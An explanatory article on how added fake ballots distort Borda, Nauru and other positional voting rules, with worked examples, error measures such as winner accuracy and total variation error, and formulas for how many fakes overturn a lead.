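# How Fake Votes Affect Borda, Nauru and Other Positional Voting Rules Used to Aggregate Preferences

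## Positional voting rules and the ways a vote count can be corrupted

A positional voting rule combines many people's rankings into one result. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, each option earns points for its place in each ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Committees, sports awards and a few legislatures choose winners this way, and companies can use the same method to compare alternatives that their users have ranked. The best-known positional rule is the Borda count. The less familiar Nauru rule, also called the Dowdall rule, gives far more weight to first places than the Borda count does.

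A positional vote count adds up the points from every ballot received, so anyone who can add fake ballots can change the totals. The number of points the rule gives each place largely determines how much a few fake ballots affect the winner and the scores of all the other options.

### Ballots, points and averages

A ballot here is a complete ranking of d options, without ties. Five options allow 120 different ballots. The rule itself is just a list of d numbers, the score vector (w_1, w_2, ..., w_d), in which w_j is the number of points for place j and no place earns more than the place above it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating Votes with Local Differential Privacy*, give the vectors of five common rules for five options:

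| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nauru | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| k-approval (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plurality counts only first choices, as in an ordinary election. Under anti-plurality, each voter in effect votes against one option, and k-approval gives a point to each of a voter's top k options.

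Adding the same constant to the points for every place raises every option's total by the same amount, as long as every voter ranks every option. Multiplying the points by the same positive number scales every total by that number. Neither change affects the winner, so the two textbook versions of Borda (d points down to 1, or d−1 down to 0) always give the same result on complete ballots.

This also makes it possible to compare rules on one scale. If first place is worth 1 and last place 0, the Borda points for five options are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the Nauru points are 1, 0.375, 0.167, 0.0625 and 0. Under Nauru, an option that drops from first to second loses 62.5% of the difference between first and last place, while one that drops from fourth to fifth loses about 6%. Under Borda, an option loses 25% with each place it drops.

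Dividing each option's total by the number of ballots gives its average score, and the d averages make up the average score vector. This keeps the options in the same order and makes scores comparable between surveys of different sizes. Under Borda, an option's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it, so its average divided by d−1 is the chance that a randomly drawn ballot puts it above a randomly drawn rival. Under Nauru, the average is the mean of one over the option's rank.

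Every ballot is worth the same total number of points under a given rule. With five options, that total is 10 under Borda and about 2.28 under Nauru. The options' average scores therefore add up to the same total, so one option can gain only what the others lose.

### Where Borda and Nauru come from

According to Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas* (2002), the French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda presented his "election by order of merit" to the Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published it in 1784. Borda objected that under plurality voting, a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head can still get the most first places. The Academy used his method for its internal elections for a time in the early 1800s, but the method then received little attention until the 1950s. Slovenia now uses it to fill the parliamentary seats reserved for its ethnic minorities, according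 to the Electoral Reform Society's *Borda Count*.

Desmond Dowdall, an Irishman who was secretary for justice in the Pacific island state of Nauru, devised the Nauru rule in 1971, and the country has elected its parliament with it ever since. The Electoral Act 2016, published by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, requires voters to number every candidate in order of preference. ACE Project's *Comparative Data*, part of an online reference work on elections, describes the count: a first choice earns one point, a second 0.5, a third 0.33 and so on, and the candidates with the highest totals win the seats. The country changed its name to the Republic of Naoero in 2026, as ABC News' *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero* (2026) reported.

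The choice between the two score vectors can decide who sits in parliament. At the election of October 2025, one two-seat constituency had five candidates and 488 valid ballots. Bingham Agir came second there, with 112 first places, 72 seconds, 38 thirds, 38 fourths and 228 lasts. Under the Nauru rule, these ballots were worth 112 + 36 + 12.667 + 9.5 + 45.6 = 215.767 points, enough for the second seat. Under Borda, they would have been worth 778 points, the lowest total of the five. Jansen Palik Agir, with only 44 first places but also only 48 lasts, would have scored 994 and won the seat. However, voters knew which rule would count their ballots, and some might have ranked the candidates differently under Borda. Bingham Agir has since become a deputy cabinet minister, according to ABC News' *Nauru's president has no political opponents after all lawmakers joined the government* (2026).

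An average score leaves out much of the information in the voters' rankings. With five options, one that everybody ranks third and one that half the voters rank first and half rank last both average 2 under Borda. Under Nauru, the option that everybody ranks third averages 0.33, while the divisive one averages 0.6.

### A four-ballot example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the Borda count with four voters and five options, A1 to A5. The ballots, best option first, are:

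- Voter 1: A3, A2, A1, A4, A5
- Voter 2: A2, A3, A5, A4, A1
- Voter 3: A5, A2, A3, A4, A1
- Voter 4: A1, A2, A5, A3, A4

Take A2. It is second, first, second and second, which makes 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 13 Borda points, or 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5 Nauru points. The same arithmetic for all five gives:

| Option | Borda total | Borda average | Nauru total | Nauru average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
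| A2 | 13 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| A3 | 10 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 0.52 |
| A4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| A5 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 0.47 |

Both rules happen to produce the same order (A2, A3, A5, A1, A4). A2 wins because no voter ranks it below second. Plurality would have produced a four-way tie, since four options have one first place each. A2's average Borda score is 3.25 out of a possible 4, so a random ballot ranks it above a random rival about 81% of the time.

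### Four kinds of corruption

People use "vote manipulation" to mean several different things, which do different amounts of damage per ballot. Suppose somebody wants A3 to beat A2 in the example under Borda, where A2 leads by 3 points.

One way to corrupt a vote count is to add fake ballots, which belong to no real participant. The adversary controls every place on the fake ballots but can't change the honest ones. From here on, n is the number of honest ballots and f the number of fakes, so the aggregator (whoever adds up the points) unknowingly counts n + f ballots.

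The adversary needs no knowledge of the race to cast a random fake ballot, drawn uniformly from all possible rankings. A targeted ballot puts the runner-up first and the leader last, so the adversary needs to know only which options those are. Wang and colleagues simulate both levels of knowledge. In the example, one targeted ballot gives A3 four points and A2 none, and A3 wins by 14 to 13.

A real voter who misreports can shift the margin less than a fake vote can. Voter 1 is the only one of the four who prefers A3 to A2, and honestly ranks them first and second. Moving A2 to the bottom takes 3 points from it, which yields a tie at 10. Voter 1 can't give A3 any more points because A3 was already first. In general, a voter who honestly prefers the runner-up already gives it at least a one-point edge over the leader, so lying can add only the difference between that edge and the largest edge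 a ballot allows.

Reilly describes this move, ranking the strongest rival last, as one of the main weaknesses of the Borda count, along with leaving some candidates unranked, which Nauru's law prevents by making voters number everyone. The voter controls one ballot and needs a fair idea of who the front-runners are. Wang and colleagues cite older work showing that, under positional rules, a simple greedy procedure quickly finds a successful strategic ballot whenever one exists. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with an option that can stand there without overtaking the favourite. The procedure assumes that the voter knows everyone else's points.

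Altering real ballots is the most powerful of the four attacks per ballot. A dishonest official, or an intruder with write access to the database, replaces a voter's ranking with a different one. Bribing a voter has the same effect. If the adversary rewrites voter 4's ballot so that A3 comes first and A2 last, A3 gains 3 points and A2 loses 3, a swing of 6 compared with 4 for the added ballot. The swing can reach twice that of an added ballot because each rewritten ballot removes honest support as well as adding dishonest support. The adversary may also be able to read the ballots first and pick the ones most worth changing. Because the number of ballots stays the same, comparing it with the number of voters does not expose the attack.

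Random mistakes involve no adversary who knows the votes or controls the errors. A voter may misread the instructions, a clerk may type a 4 for a 1, or a bored participant may click through the ballot. In the simplest model, these errors mostly narrow the gaps between scores. If a share p of the ballots become uniformly random rankings of five options, each option's expected Borda average is (1 − p) times its honest average plus 2p, because a random ballot gives every option 2 points on average. With p = 10%, A2 falls from 3.25 to 3.125 and A4 rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The expected order stays the same, but chance can still change the winner in a small or close count.

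Real mistakes often favour some candidates over others. For instance, voters who number straight down the ballot paper all favour the candidate at the top. Nauru's candidates draw folded numbers from an opaque container to settle the order on the ballot paper, so this advantage is assigned at random, but it still exists.

The boundaries matter because a measure that works against one kind can do nothing against another, or make it worse. Wang and colleagues found that when each voter randomises the ballot for privacy before sending it, a voter who misreports has less influence on the result, but an added fake ballot does more harm. At a Nauruan polling station, an officer checks the voter's identity, crosses the name off the list and hands over one initialled ballot paper. This is a good barrier to extra ballots, but it doesn't stop a voter from ranking the strongest rival last.

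The discussion below deals mainly with added fake ballots. These are the natural concern when people vote through online accounts and there is no list of who is entitled to an account. Their effect can also be measured against a clear standard, because all n honest ballots remain in the count and their average score vector is the correct result.

### Why the winner may not be enough

An election only has to identify one or more winners, but many other users of ranked data also need the scores. A company that asks customers to rank five designs may want to know whether the second is nearly as popular as the first and cheaper to make. The rest of the order also matters if the winner turns out to be unavailable. A system that learns from the scores, such as a reward model (a program trained on human judgements to grade another model's answers), depends on them even more, because the size of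 the gap between two options can affect how strongly training favours one over the other.

Fake ballots can distort the scores and ranking without changing the winner, so checking only the winner can miss them. Suppose the example gains one fake ballot that reads A4, A2, A3, A5, A1. A2 still wins under Borda, with 16 points to A3's 12. But A4's average rises from 0.75 to 1.4 and A1's falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so A1 replaces A4, the four real voters' least-liked option, in last place.

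## Measuring the damage: winner accuracy, loss of winner and total variation error

To put a number on damage like this, a tester compares two lists of average scores. Let h_j be option j's average over the n honest ballots, and e_j the average that the aggregator publishes after fake ballots, privacy noise or both have distorted the count. Let a be the honest winner (the option with the largest h) and b the published winner (the option with the largest e). In this notation, Wang and colleagues define these four measures:

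- Accuracy of winner is the probability that b = a.
- Loss of winner is the expected value of h_a − h_b.
- Total variation error is the expected value of |e_1 − h_1| + |e_2 − h_2| + ... + |e_d − h_d|.
- Maximum absolute error is the expected value of the largest of those d absolute differences.

The expected values average over everything random in the setup, such as the simulated voters, the random fake ballots and the privacy noise. The tester estimates them by averaging over simulated trials. A single real count gives one value of each measure, so its winner accuracy is either 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues also define a mean squared error, which adds up the squared differences, but they calculate it by formula and leave it out of their simulation results.

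### One fake ballot in the four-ballot example

Suppose an adversary adds one targeted Borda ballot to the four-voter example, ranking A3 first, followed by A5, A1, A4 and A2. The published averages now cover five ballots.

| Option | Honest total | Honest average | New total | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1.50 | 8 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| A2 | 13 | 3.25 | 13 | 2.60 | −0.65 |
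| A3 | 10 | 2.50 | 14 | 2.80 | +0.30 |
| A4 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| A5 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 2.20 | +0.20 |

A3 wins by 14 points to 13, so accuracy is 0. The loss of winner is 3.25 − 2.50 = 0.75. The total variation error is 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 1.3, and the maximum absolute error is 0.65, for A2.

Both averages used to calculate the loss of winner come from the honest column. Subtracting the published averages instead (2.80 − 2.60 = 0.20) gives A3's apparent lead, which does not measure harm.

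The fake ballot from the end of the last section, which ranks A4, A2, A3, A5, A1, changes the averages of A1 to A5 by −0.30, −0.05, −0.10, +0.65 and −0.20. These changes are the same sizes as in the previous attack but in a different order, so the total variation error is again 1.3, the maximum absolute error 0.65 and the squared error 0.565. But A2 still wins, so accuracy is 1 and the loss of winner is 0. A tester who looks only at the size of the score changes can't tell the two attacks apart.

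### What each measure detects and misses

Accuracy measures only whether the honest winner is still elected, so every wrong winner counts as one failure. In the example, electing A3 and electing A4, the option the voters like least, count the same, although the losses are 0.75 and 2.5. If the honest winner leads by a single point among 10,000 ballots, electing the runner-up is also one failure, with a loss of only 0.0001. Accuracy also doesn't measure anything below first place.

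Loss of winner does distinguish choosing a nearly tied option from choosing a much worse one. It is zero whenever the right option wins, so its average equals the error rate times the average gap in the trials that went wrong. Research on bandit problems, where an experimenter has to find the best of several options from noisy trials, uses the same two measures, but calls the error rate the "probability of misidentification" and the loss the "simple regret". *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) defines simple regret as a sum over the wrong options, each contributing its gap times the probability of choosing it. *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) notes that with only two options, this is the gap between them times the probability of error.

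Dividing the average loss by the error rate gives the average loss when the wrong option wins. If the wrong option wins 10% of trials and the average loss across all trials is 0.02, the wrong winners are on average 0.2 points worse than the right ones.

The loss can therefore be small even when fake votes often change the winner between two close options. This hardly matters to a company choosing between two designs that its customers like about equally, but a candidate for parliament who loses narrowly still loses the whole seat.

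Total variation error measures distortion anywhere in the list, so it is the more useful measure for anyone who relies on the scores themselves. But it can be large even when the winner doesn't change, as in the A4 ballot, and it doesn't identify the options affected. Maximum absolute error gives the size of the worst single distortion, but doesn't show whether one score or several were badly distorted.

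Without privacy noise, when the averages divide by all the ballots, the options' gains and losses add up to zero. The total variation error is then at least twice the maximum absolute error. In the example it is exactly twice, because A2 alone lost everything that the other four gained.

Errors in the scores also put a limit on the loss of winner. The honest gap between a and b can be split into three parts:

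h_a − h_b = (h_a − e_a) + (e_a − e_b) + (e_b − h_b)

The middle part can't be positive, because b won the published count. Neither of the other parts can exceed the maximum absolute error. So in any one trial, the loss of winner is at most twice the maximum absolute error, and the winner can't change if the honest lead is larger than that. If the lead is smaller, the winner may change. In the example, A2's lead of 0.75 is smaller than twice the maximum absolute error, which is 1.3, and only one of the two fake ballots changed the winner.

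None of the four measures tracks the order of the other options. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses one that does. It studies attackers who want to push certain items down a popularity ranking, and it counts the pairs in which another item overtakes a targeted one. If we similarly count reversed pairs, each of the two fake ballots above scores 1, because one reverses A2 and A3 and the other reverses A1 and A4.

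### Putting Borda and Nauru on one scale

Total variation error, maximum absolute error and loss of winner are all measured in points, and a point is a much larger share of a Nauru ballot than of a Borda ballot. With eight options, a Borda ballot has 7 + 6 + ... + 0 = 28 points in total, while a Nauru ballot has 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8, or about 2.72. An error of 0.5 points is therefore 1.8% of a Borda ballot's total but 18% of a Nauru ballot's.

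The units are arbitrary even within one rule. *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators* (Fujishige and Nakada, 2026) shows that if the points for every place are multiplied by α and then increased by β, the average scores change in the same way. The constant β cancels out of e_j − h_j, but every raw error is multiplied by α. Borda would therefore look ten times more fragile if it awarded 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points instead of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

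One fix is to divide each score by the total points on a ballot, so that the scores become shares adding up to 1. In the example, A2's share falls from 32.5% to 26%. The absolute differences in shares add up to 0.13. Half of that, 0.065, is the usual total variation distance in probability theory, and here it means that 6.5% of all the points have moved from one option to others. Wang and colleagues' total variation error omits the factor of one half, so comparing it with a total variation distance from another source requires both converting it to shares and halving it.

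The other repair is to divide the errors by w_1 − w_d, which puts them on the earlier scale, where last place scores 0 and first place scores 1. With five options, the divisor is 4 for Borda and 0.8 for Nauru. An error of 1 in an option's average then means that the option went from last on every ballot to first on every ballot, or the reverse.

The same fake ballot also makes A3 the winner under Nauru, by 3.08 points to 2.70. The two rules then compare as follows:

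| Measure | Borda | Nauru | Borda ÷ Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation error, in points | 1.3 | 0.21 | 6.2 |
| Half the total difference in shares | 0.065 | 0.046 | 1.4 |
| Total variation error ÷ (w_1 − w_d) | 0.325 | 0.263 | 1.2 |
| Loss of winner, in points | 0.75 | 0.104 | 7.2 |
| Loss of winner ÷ (w_1 − w_d) | 0.188 | 0.130 | 1.4 |

Measured in raw points, Borda seems to suffer six or seven times as much damage as Nauru. After either repair, the difference is 20% to 45%.

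However, shares depend on how many points the last option gets, which is a convention. Nauru gives it 1/d of a point, or 1/5 when there are five options. Subtracting 1/5 from every place leaves the errors in points unchanged but reduces the ballot's total from 2.28 points to 1.28. Half the difference in shares then rises from 0.046 to 0.082, which is more than Borda's 0.065. Fujishige and Nakada also write Borda with points centred on zero (4, 2, 0, −2, −4 for five options). Those points sum to zero, so shares are undefined.

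Dividing by w_1 − w_d gives the same result for every such version, so it is the safer way to compare two rules. Shares are easier to interpret when there is only one rule and its points are fixed. Accuracy needs no adjustment because it isn't measured in points.

### What a tester has to report

A published error is hard to interpret without four details: the honest baseline, the denominator, the tie-breaking rule and the number of trials.

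Wang and colleagues use the true averages of the honest ballots as their baseline. Privacy noise alone moves the published averages away from these, so a tester also needs a run with no fake users (f = 0) to see how much error was already there. Zhan and colleagues instead compare the estimated rankings before and after the attack. This isolates the effect of the fake users but treats the earlier ranking as correct, even though noise may already have distorted it.

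*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) defines the right winner as the one the same rule would have chosen without privacy. Its standard requires a method to choose that winner with high probability in every election whose margin is large enough. A method could do well on average in a simulation and still fail this standard on one set of ballots.

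The choice of denominator can change the total variation error severalfold. In the example, dividing the new totals by n + f = 5 gave an error of 1.3. Dividing them by n = 4 gives 2.5 however the fake Borda ballot ranks the candidates, because every such ballot adds 10 points and 10/4 = 2.5.

The problem remains even with only a few fake ballots. If 12,000 voters vote in the same proportions as the original four, and we add 120 fake ballots, one for each possible ranking, every option gains 240 points and the gaps between the totals don't change. Dividing by 12,000 gives a total variation error of 0.1, while dividing by 12,120 gives 0.035. Wang and colleagues define the average with n in the denominator, but don't state which number they used after adding fake ballots. This doesn't affect their accuracy or loss of winner, because both denominators produce the same winner.

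When options tie, the tie-breaking rule can determine whether the result counts as a success or a failure. If the fake ballot had been A3, A5, A1, A2, A4, A2 and A3 would have tied at 14 points. Alphabetical tie-breaking gives an accuracy of 1 and a loss of 0; reverse alphabetical gives 0 and 0.75; a coin toss gives 0.5 and 0.375 on average. Wang and colleagues pick the option with the highest average and specify no rule for ties, while Hillebrand and colleagues assume a fixed tie-breaking order. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes a measure that doesn't require breaking ties. It divides the number of options in both sets of winners by the number in at least one, which gives 1/2 here.

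How often this matters depends on the rule and the number of voters. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) shows that if voters pick their rankings uniformly at random, the chance of a tie under Borda shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With a hundred times as many voters, ties are about a tenth as likely. In real rankings from the PrefLib collection, Xia found ties in 1.6% of cases under Borda but 31.3% under anti-plurality. The anti-plurality figure includes some data sets with more options than voters.

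Two tie-breaking rules can produce similar totals but different individual results. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tests benchmark rankings of AI models for regular patterns. One such pattern appeared in 1,426 configurations with alphabetical tie-breaking and 1,342 with reverse alphabetical, but only 1,208 configurations had it under both.

The number of trials, R, determines how small an effect a tester can detect. The standard error of a measured accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/R). For the other measures, it is the standard deviation across trials divided by √R. Wang and colleagues averaged 400 simulations for each result. At an accuracy of 90%, that gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±3 points. A real drop from 90% to 89% would be too small to detect reliably if the tester simulated new voters for each condition. Cutting the standard error to half a percentage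 point would take 3,600 trials.

Reusing the same simulated voters with and without the fake ballots takes less computation, because most of the chance variation cancels out. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) recommends this kind of matching when comparing methods. It also reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal and found that 93 never mentioned the standard errors of their results. Only 4 of the 87 that reported a number of trials justified it. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set the number of trials in advance from the variation in a pilot run and kept to it after the results came in.

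The standard error formula for accuracy is unreliable when no trial fails. If the honest winner wins all 400 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level.

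## Calculating how many fake ballots are enough

Two formulas describe most of what fake ballots do to a positional count. The first gives the distortion of the average scores, which depends on the share of fake ballots and how much they differ from the honest ones. The second gives the number of fake ballots needed to catch the leader, which depends on the size of the lead and the difference between the points for first and last place. Both assume that voters submit their rankings without adding noise for privacy.

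### How far the scores move

As before, h_j is option j's average over the n honest ballots. Let g_j be its average over the f fake ones. The aggregator counts all n + f ballots, so the published average is

e_j = (n·h_j + f·g_j) / (n + f)

Write β for the fake share of all ballots, f/(n + f). The published average is then (1 − β)·h_j + β·g_j, and subtracting h_j leaves

e_j − h_j = β·(g_j − h_j)

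Each option's average therefore moves a fraction β of the way from its honest value to its fake value. Adding up the absolute differences gives

total variation error = β × (|g_1 − h_1| + |g_2 − h_2| + ... + |g_d − h_d|)

In the four-ballot example, the points on the fake ballot A3, A5, A1, A4, A2 differ from the honest averages by 6.5 in total. With one fake ballot among five, β is 0.2 and the error is 1.3, as before.

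The error is largest when the fake ballots reverse the honest ranking. If the voters score X above Y and a fake ballot also puts X above Y, swapping the two on the fake ballot never makes the sum of differences smaller, and enough of these swaps produce the reverse order. In the example, the reversed ballot is A4, A1, A5, A3, A2. It causes an error of 1.9, but A2 still wins with 13 points to A3's 11.

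The error that fake ballots can cause also has an upper limit that holds for any set of honest ballots. Wang and colleagues prove that two ballots can differ by at most |w_1 − w_d| + |w_2 − w_{d−1}| + ... + |w_d − w_1| points in total, and use this maximum to decide how much privacy noise a ballot needs. The average fake ballot and the average honest ballot can't differ by more than this either, so the total variation error is at most β times the maximum. With eight options, the maximum is 32 for Borda and 2.90 for Nauru. If 500 fake ballots join 10,000 honest ones, β is 4.76%, so the total variation error is at most 1.52 points under Borda and 0.138 under Nauru. Dividing these limits by w_1 − w_d gives 0.22 and 0.16.

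### How many ballots it takes to catch the leader

Let L be the leader's lead over the runner-up in total points. A fake ballot closes the gap fastest when it puts the runner-up first and the leader last, which takes w_1 − w_d points off the lead. The number of fakes needed is therefore

f = L / (w_1 − w_d), rounded up

Fewer fake ballots can't be enough, because each ballot can close the gap between the leader and the runner-up by at most w_1 − w_d. Backing a different option wouldn't help, since every other option trails the leader by at least as much as the runner-up does.

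The fake ballots cannot lift a third option above the runner-up. The third option starts with no more points than the runner-up, and each fake ballot gives it at most w_2 points while giving the runner-up w_1. The formula's number is therefore exact, and the adversary can fill in the other d − 2 places in any order.

When L is a multiple of w_1 − w_d, this number of fake ballots produces a tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides the winner. Adding one more fake ballot produces an outright win. In the four-ballot example, the formula gives 3/4, which rounds up to one fake ballot.

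Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, use similar reasoning for real voters who misreport. They show that finding the smallest group able to change the result only requires considering groups that back the runner-up, and that these voters lose nothing by putting it first. Their problem is more complicated because a voter who already favours the runner-up can help it less than a fake ballot does.

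Dividing both sides by n shows that f/n equals the leader's lead in average score divided by w_1 − w_d. This ratio, m, is the lead on a scale where last place is worth 0 and first place 1. If the leader is ahead by 3% of that scale, fake ballots equal to 3% of the honest ballots will erase the lead under any positional rule. Fake ballots then make up m/(1 + m) of all ballots, or 2.9% in this example.

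Since m can't exceed 1, n fake ballots, one for each real voter, are enough for at least a tie under any positional rule.

An adversary has to know the lead as well as the two front-runners to use the formula. But an adversary who knows only the front-runners can cast more ballots than seem necessary, because extra targeted ballots never undo a win.

### Targeted and random ballots

Suppose the adversary adds 500 ballots to a count with eight options. This is the largest attack that Wang and colleagues simulate against 10,000 honest voters. Targeted ballots reduce the lead by 500 × 7 = 3,500 points under Borda and by 500 × 0.875 = 437.5 points under Nauru.

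Random ballots favour neither front-runner on average, so they change the lead only by chance. To find the size of that chance effect, let σ² be the variance of the d numbers in the score vector. Pritchard and Wilson show that on a random ballot each option's points have variance σ², and that any two options' points have covariance −σ²/(d − 1). The covariance is negative because two options can't occupy the same place. The difference between their points therefore has variance

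2σ² + 2σ²/(d − 1) = 2σ²·d/(d − 1)

For Borda with eight options, σ² is 5.25 and the variance of the difference is 12, so its standard deviation is 3.46 points per ballot. Over 500 independent ballots, it grows by a factor of √500, to about 77 points. For Nauru, σ² is 0.0755, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.415 points per ballot and about 9.3 points over all 500.

| 500 fake ballots, 8 options | Borda | Nauru |
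|---|---|---|
| Targeted: points taken off the lead | 3,500 | 437.5 |
| Random: standard deviation of the change in the lead | 77 | 9.3 |
| Ratio | 45 | 47 |

The advantage of targeted ballots over random ones grows with the number of fake ballots, f, because the effect of targeted ballots is proportional to f, while the standard deviation of the effect of random ballots is proportional to √f. A single targeted Borda ballot moves the lead by only about twice the standard deviation of a random one. An adversary would need more than a million random ballots to reach a standard deviation of 3,500 points, and even then the runner-up would gain 3,500 points or more only about one time in six.

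Random ballots can still harm the scores by pulling every option's average towards the middle. Random mistakes have the same effect, but here β replaces the share of spoiled ballots. Suppose 10,000 honest voters all rank eight options in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H. Under Borda, A leads B by 10,000 points. The table shows the effect of 500 fake ballots of different kinds.

| Fake ballots | Total variation error | A's lead over B afterwards |
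|---|---|---|
| Honest order reversed (H first, A last) | 1.52 | 9,500 |
| B first, A last, the others reversed | 1.24 | 6,500 |
| Random | about 0.76 | 10,000, give or take 77 |
| B first, A last, the others in honest order | 0.67 | 6,500 |

The last row has the smallest error but cuts the lead by 3,500 points, while the top row has more than twice the error and cuts it by only 500. An adversary who cares only about the winner can keep the distortion fairly low by leaving the other six options in the order the voters prefer. One who also wants to distort the scores can reverse that order without weakening the main attack.

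### Ten thousand identical ballots

The threshold can differ a lot between rules, even for the same 10,000 ballots. Every voter puts A first and B second, so A leads B by 10,000 × (w_1 − w_2).

Under Borda, A leads by 10,000 points and each fake ballot cuts the lead by 7, so 1,429 fakes are enough, or 12.5% of all ballots. Under Nauru, the lead is 5,000 points, but each fake cuts it by 0.875, so the adversary needs 5,715 fakes, or 36% of all ballots. Under plurality, B starts with no points and needs 10,000 fakes to tie and 10,001 to win. Under anti-plurality and 2-approval, two other common rules, A and B are already tied without any fakes.

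Borda does badly here because unanimous voters can give A only one point more than B, while a fake ballot can give B seven points more than A. With d options and n identical ballots, the threshold is n/(d − 1) fakes, which is a share of

[n/(d − 1)] / [n + n/(d − 1)] = 1/d

of all ballots. The corresponding share for Nauru is d/(3d − 2), which never falls below a third. The next table gives both for the numbers of options that Wang and colleagues simulate.

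| Options | Borda: fakes needed | Borda: share of all ballots | Nauru: fakes needed | Nauru: share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,334 | 25.0% | 6,667 | 40.0% |
| 8 | 1,429 | 12.5% | 5,715 | 36.4% |
| 16 | 667 | 6.3% | 5,334 | 34.8% |
| 32 | 323 | 3.1% | 5,162 | 34.0% |

Adding weak options to a Borda count helps the attacker, even when the ballots aren't identical. If every honest voter ranks a new option last, the lead stays the same in points, but the difference between first and last place rises from d − 1 to d. Going from eight options to nine therefore cuts the number of fakes needed by an eighth. Under Nauru, the same change cuts it by less than 2%. Anyone who can both nominate options and create accounts can thus easily reduce the number of fakes a Borda attack needs, provided the new options really are unpopular. A new option that many voters rank between the leader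 and the runner-up increases the lead, so the attacker needs more fakes.

Borda is not always the easiest of the three rules to attack. The identical ballots in this example favor plurality and Nauru because A takes every first place. A more divided electorate of 10,000 might have 6,000 voters who rank A first and B last, and 4,000 who rank B first and A second. Half of each group list the other six options in one order, and half list them in the reverse order.

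Under Borda, A has 66,000 points, B has 28,000 and the other six have 31,000 each. The runner-up is now one of those six, and closing its 35,000-point gap with A takes 35,000/7 = 5,000 fakes. Under Nauru, A has 8,000 points and B, helped by its 4,000 first places, comes second with 4,750, so the threshold is 3,250/0.875, or 3,715 fakes. Under plurality, A leads B by only 2,000 votes.

| Rule | Identical ballots: fakes needed | Divided electorate: fakes needed |
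|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1,429 (12.5% of all ballots) | 5,000 (33%) |
| Nauru | 5,715 (36%) | 3,715 (27%) |
| Plurality | 10,000 (50%) | 2,000 (17%) |

The order of the three rules is reversed. Which one is safest in practice depends on the margins real voters produce under each.

With only two options, Borda, Nauru and plurality all amount to majority voting. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) considers a related attack, in which an adversary changes k votes. It shows that majority voting is the best defence among methods that give both candidates an equal chance, because it has the fewest combinations of votes in which the adversary can alter the result. Heilman had no equivalent result for three or more candidates.

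### Electing an option below the runner-up

So far the adversary has backed the runner-up. Making a lower-placed option win is harder because several rivals start ahead of it. Each fake ballot ranks that option first but can rank only one rival last. The other rivals also get points, and one of them may end up winning.

Take the four-ballot example again, with Borda totals of 6, 13, 10, 3 and 8 for A1 to A5, and suppose the adversary wants A4 to win. Two fake ballots would bring A4 to 11 points, which is still less than A2's 13. Three bring it to 15. For A4 to win outright, the fakes can then give A1 at most 8 points, A2 at most 1, A3 at most 4 and A5 at most 6. That is room for 19 points, and the three ballots have 18 to give out below first place, so the adversary has to arrange them carefully. If all three read A4, A5, A1, A3, A2, then A5 wins with 17 points. But these three succeed:

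- A4, A1, A5, A3, A2
- A4, A1, A3, A5, A2
- A4, A5, A1, A3, A2

A4 finishes with 15 points, ahead of A1, A3 and A5 with 14 each and A2 with 13. Three fake ballots are enough to make A4 win, even though the four real voters like it least.

Suppose the favourite trails the leader by L points. As before, it needs at least L/(w_1 − w_d) fake ballots. If the adversary rotates all the rivals evenly through the lower places, each rival gets the average of w_2 to w_d per ballot. With eight options, that average is 3 under Borda, so the favourite gains an average of 4 points per ballot on every rival. The minimum number of ballots is therefore between L/7 and L/4, apart from rounding. Under Nauru, it is between L/0.875 and L/0.755. The best arrangement therefore needs at most 43% fewer ballots than even rotation under Borda, and at most 14% fewer under Nauru. Under plurality, the arrangement makes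 no difference because the lower places earn no points.

#### Why the general problem is hard

Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard for Borda, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Two groups proved this independently in 2011. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues) showed that the problem is already hard with two added ballots. *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger) showed that two added ballots make it hard even when there are only three honest ballots.

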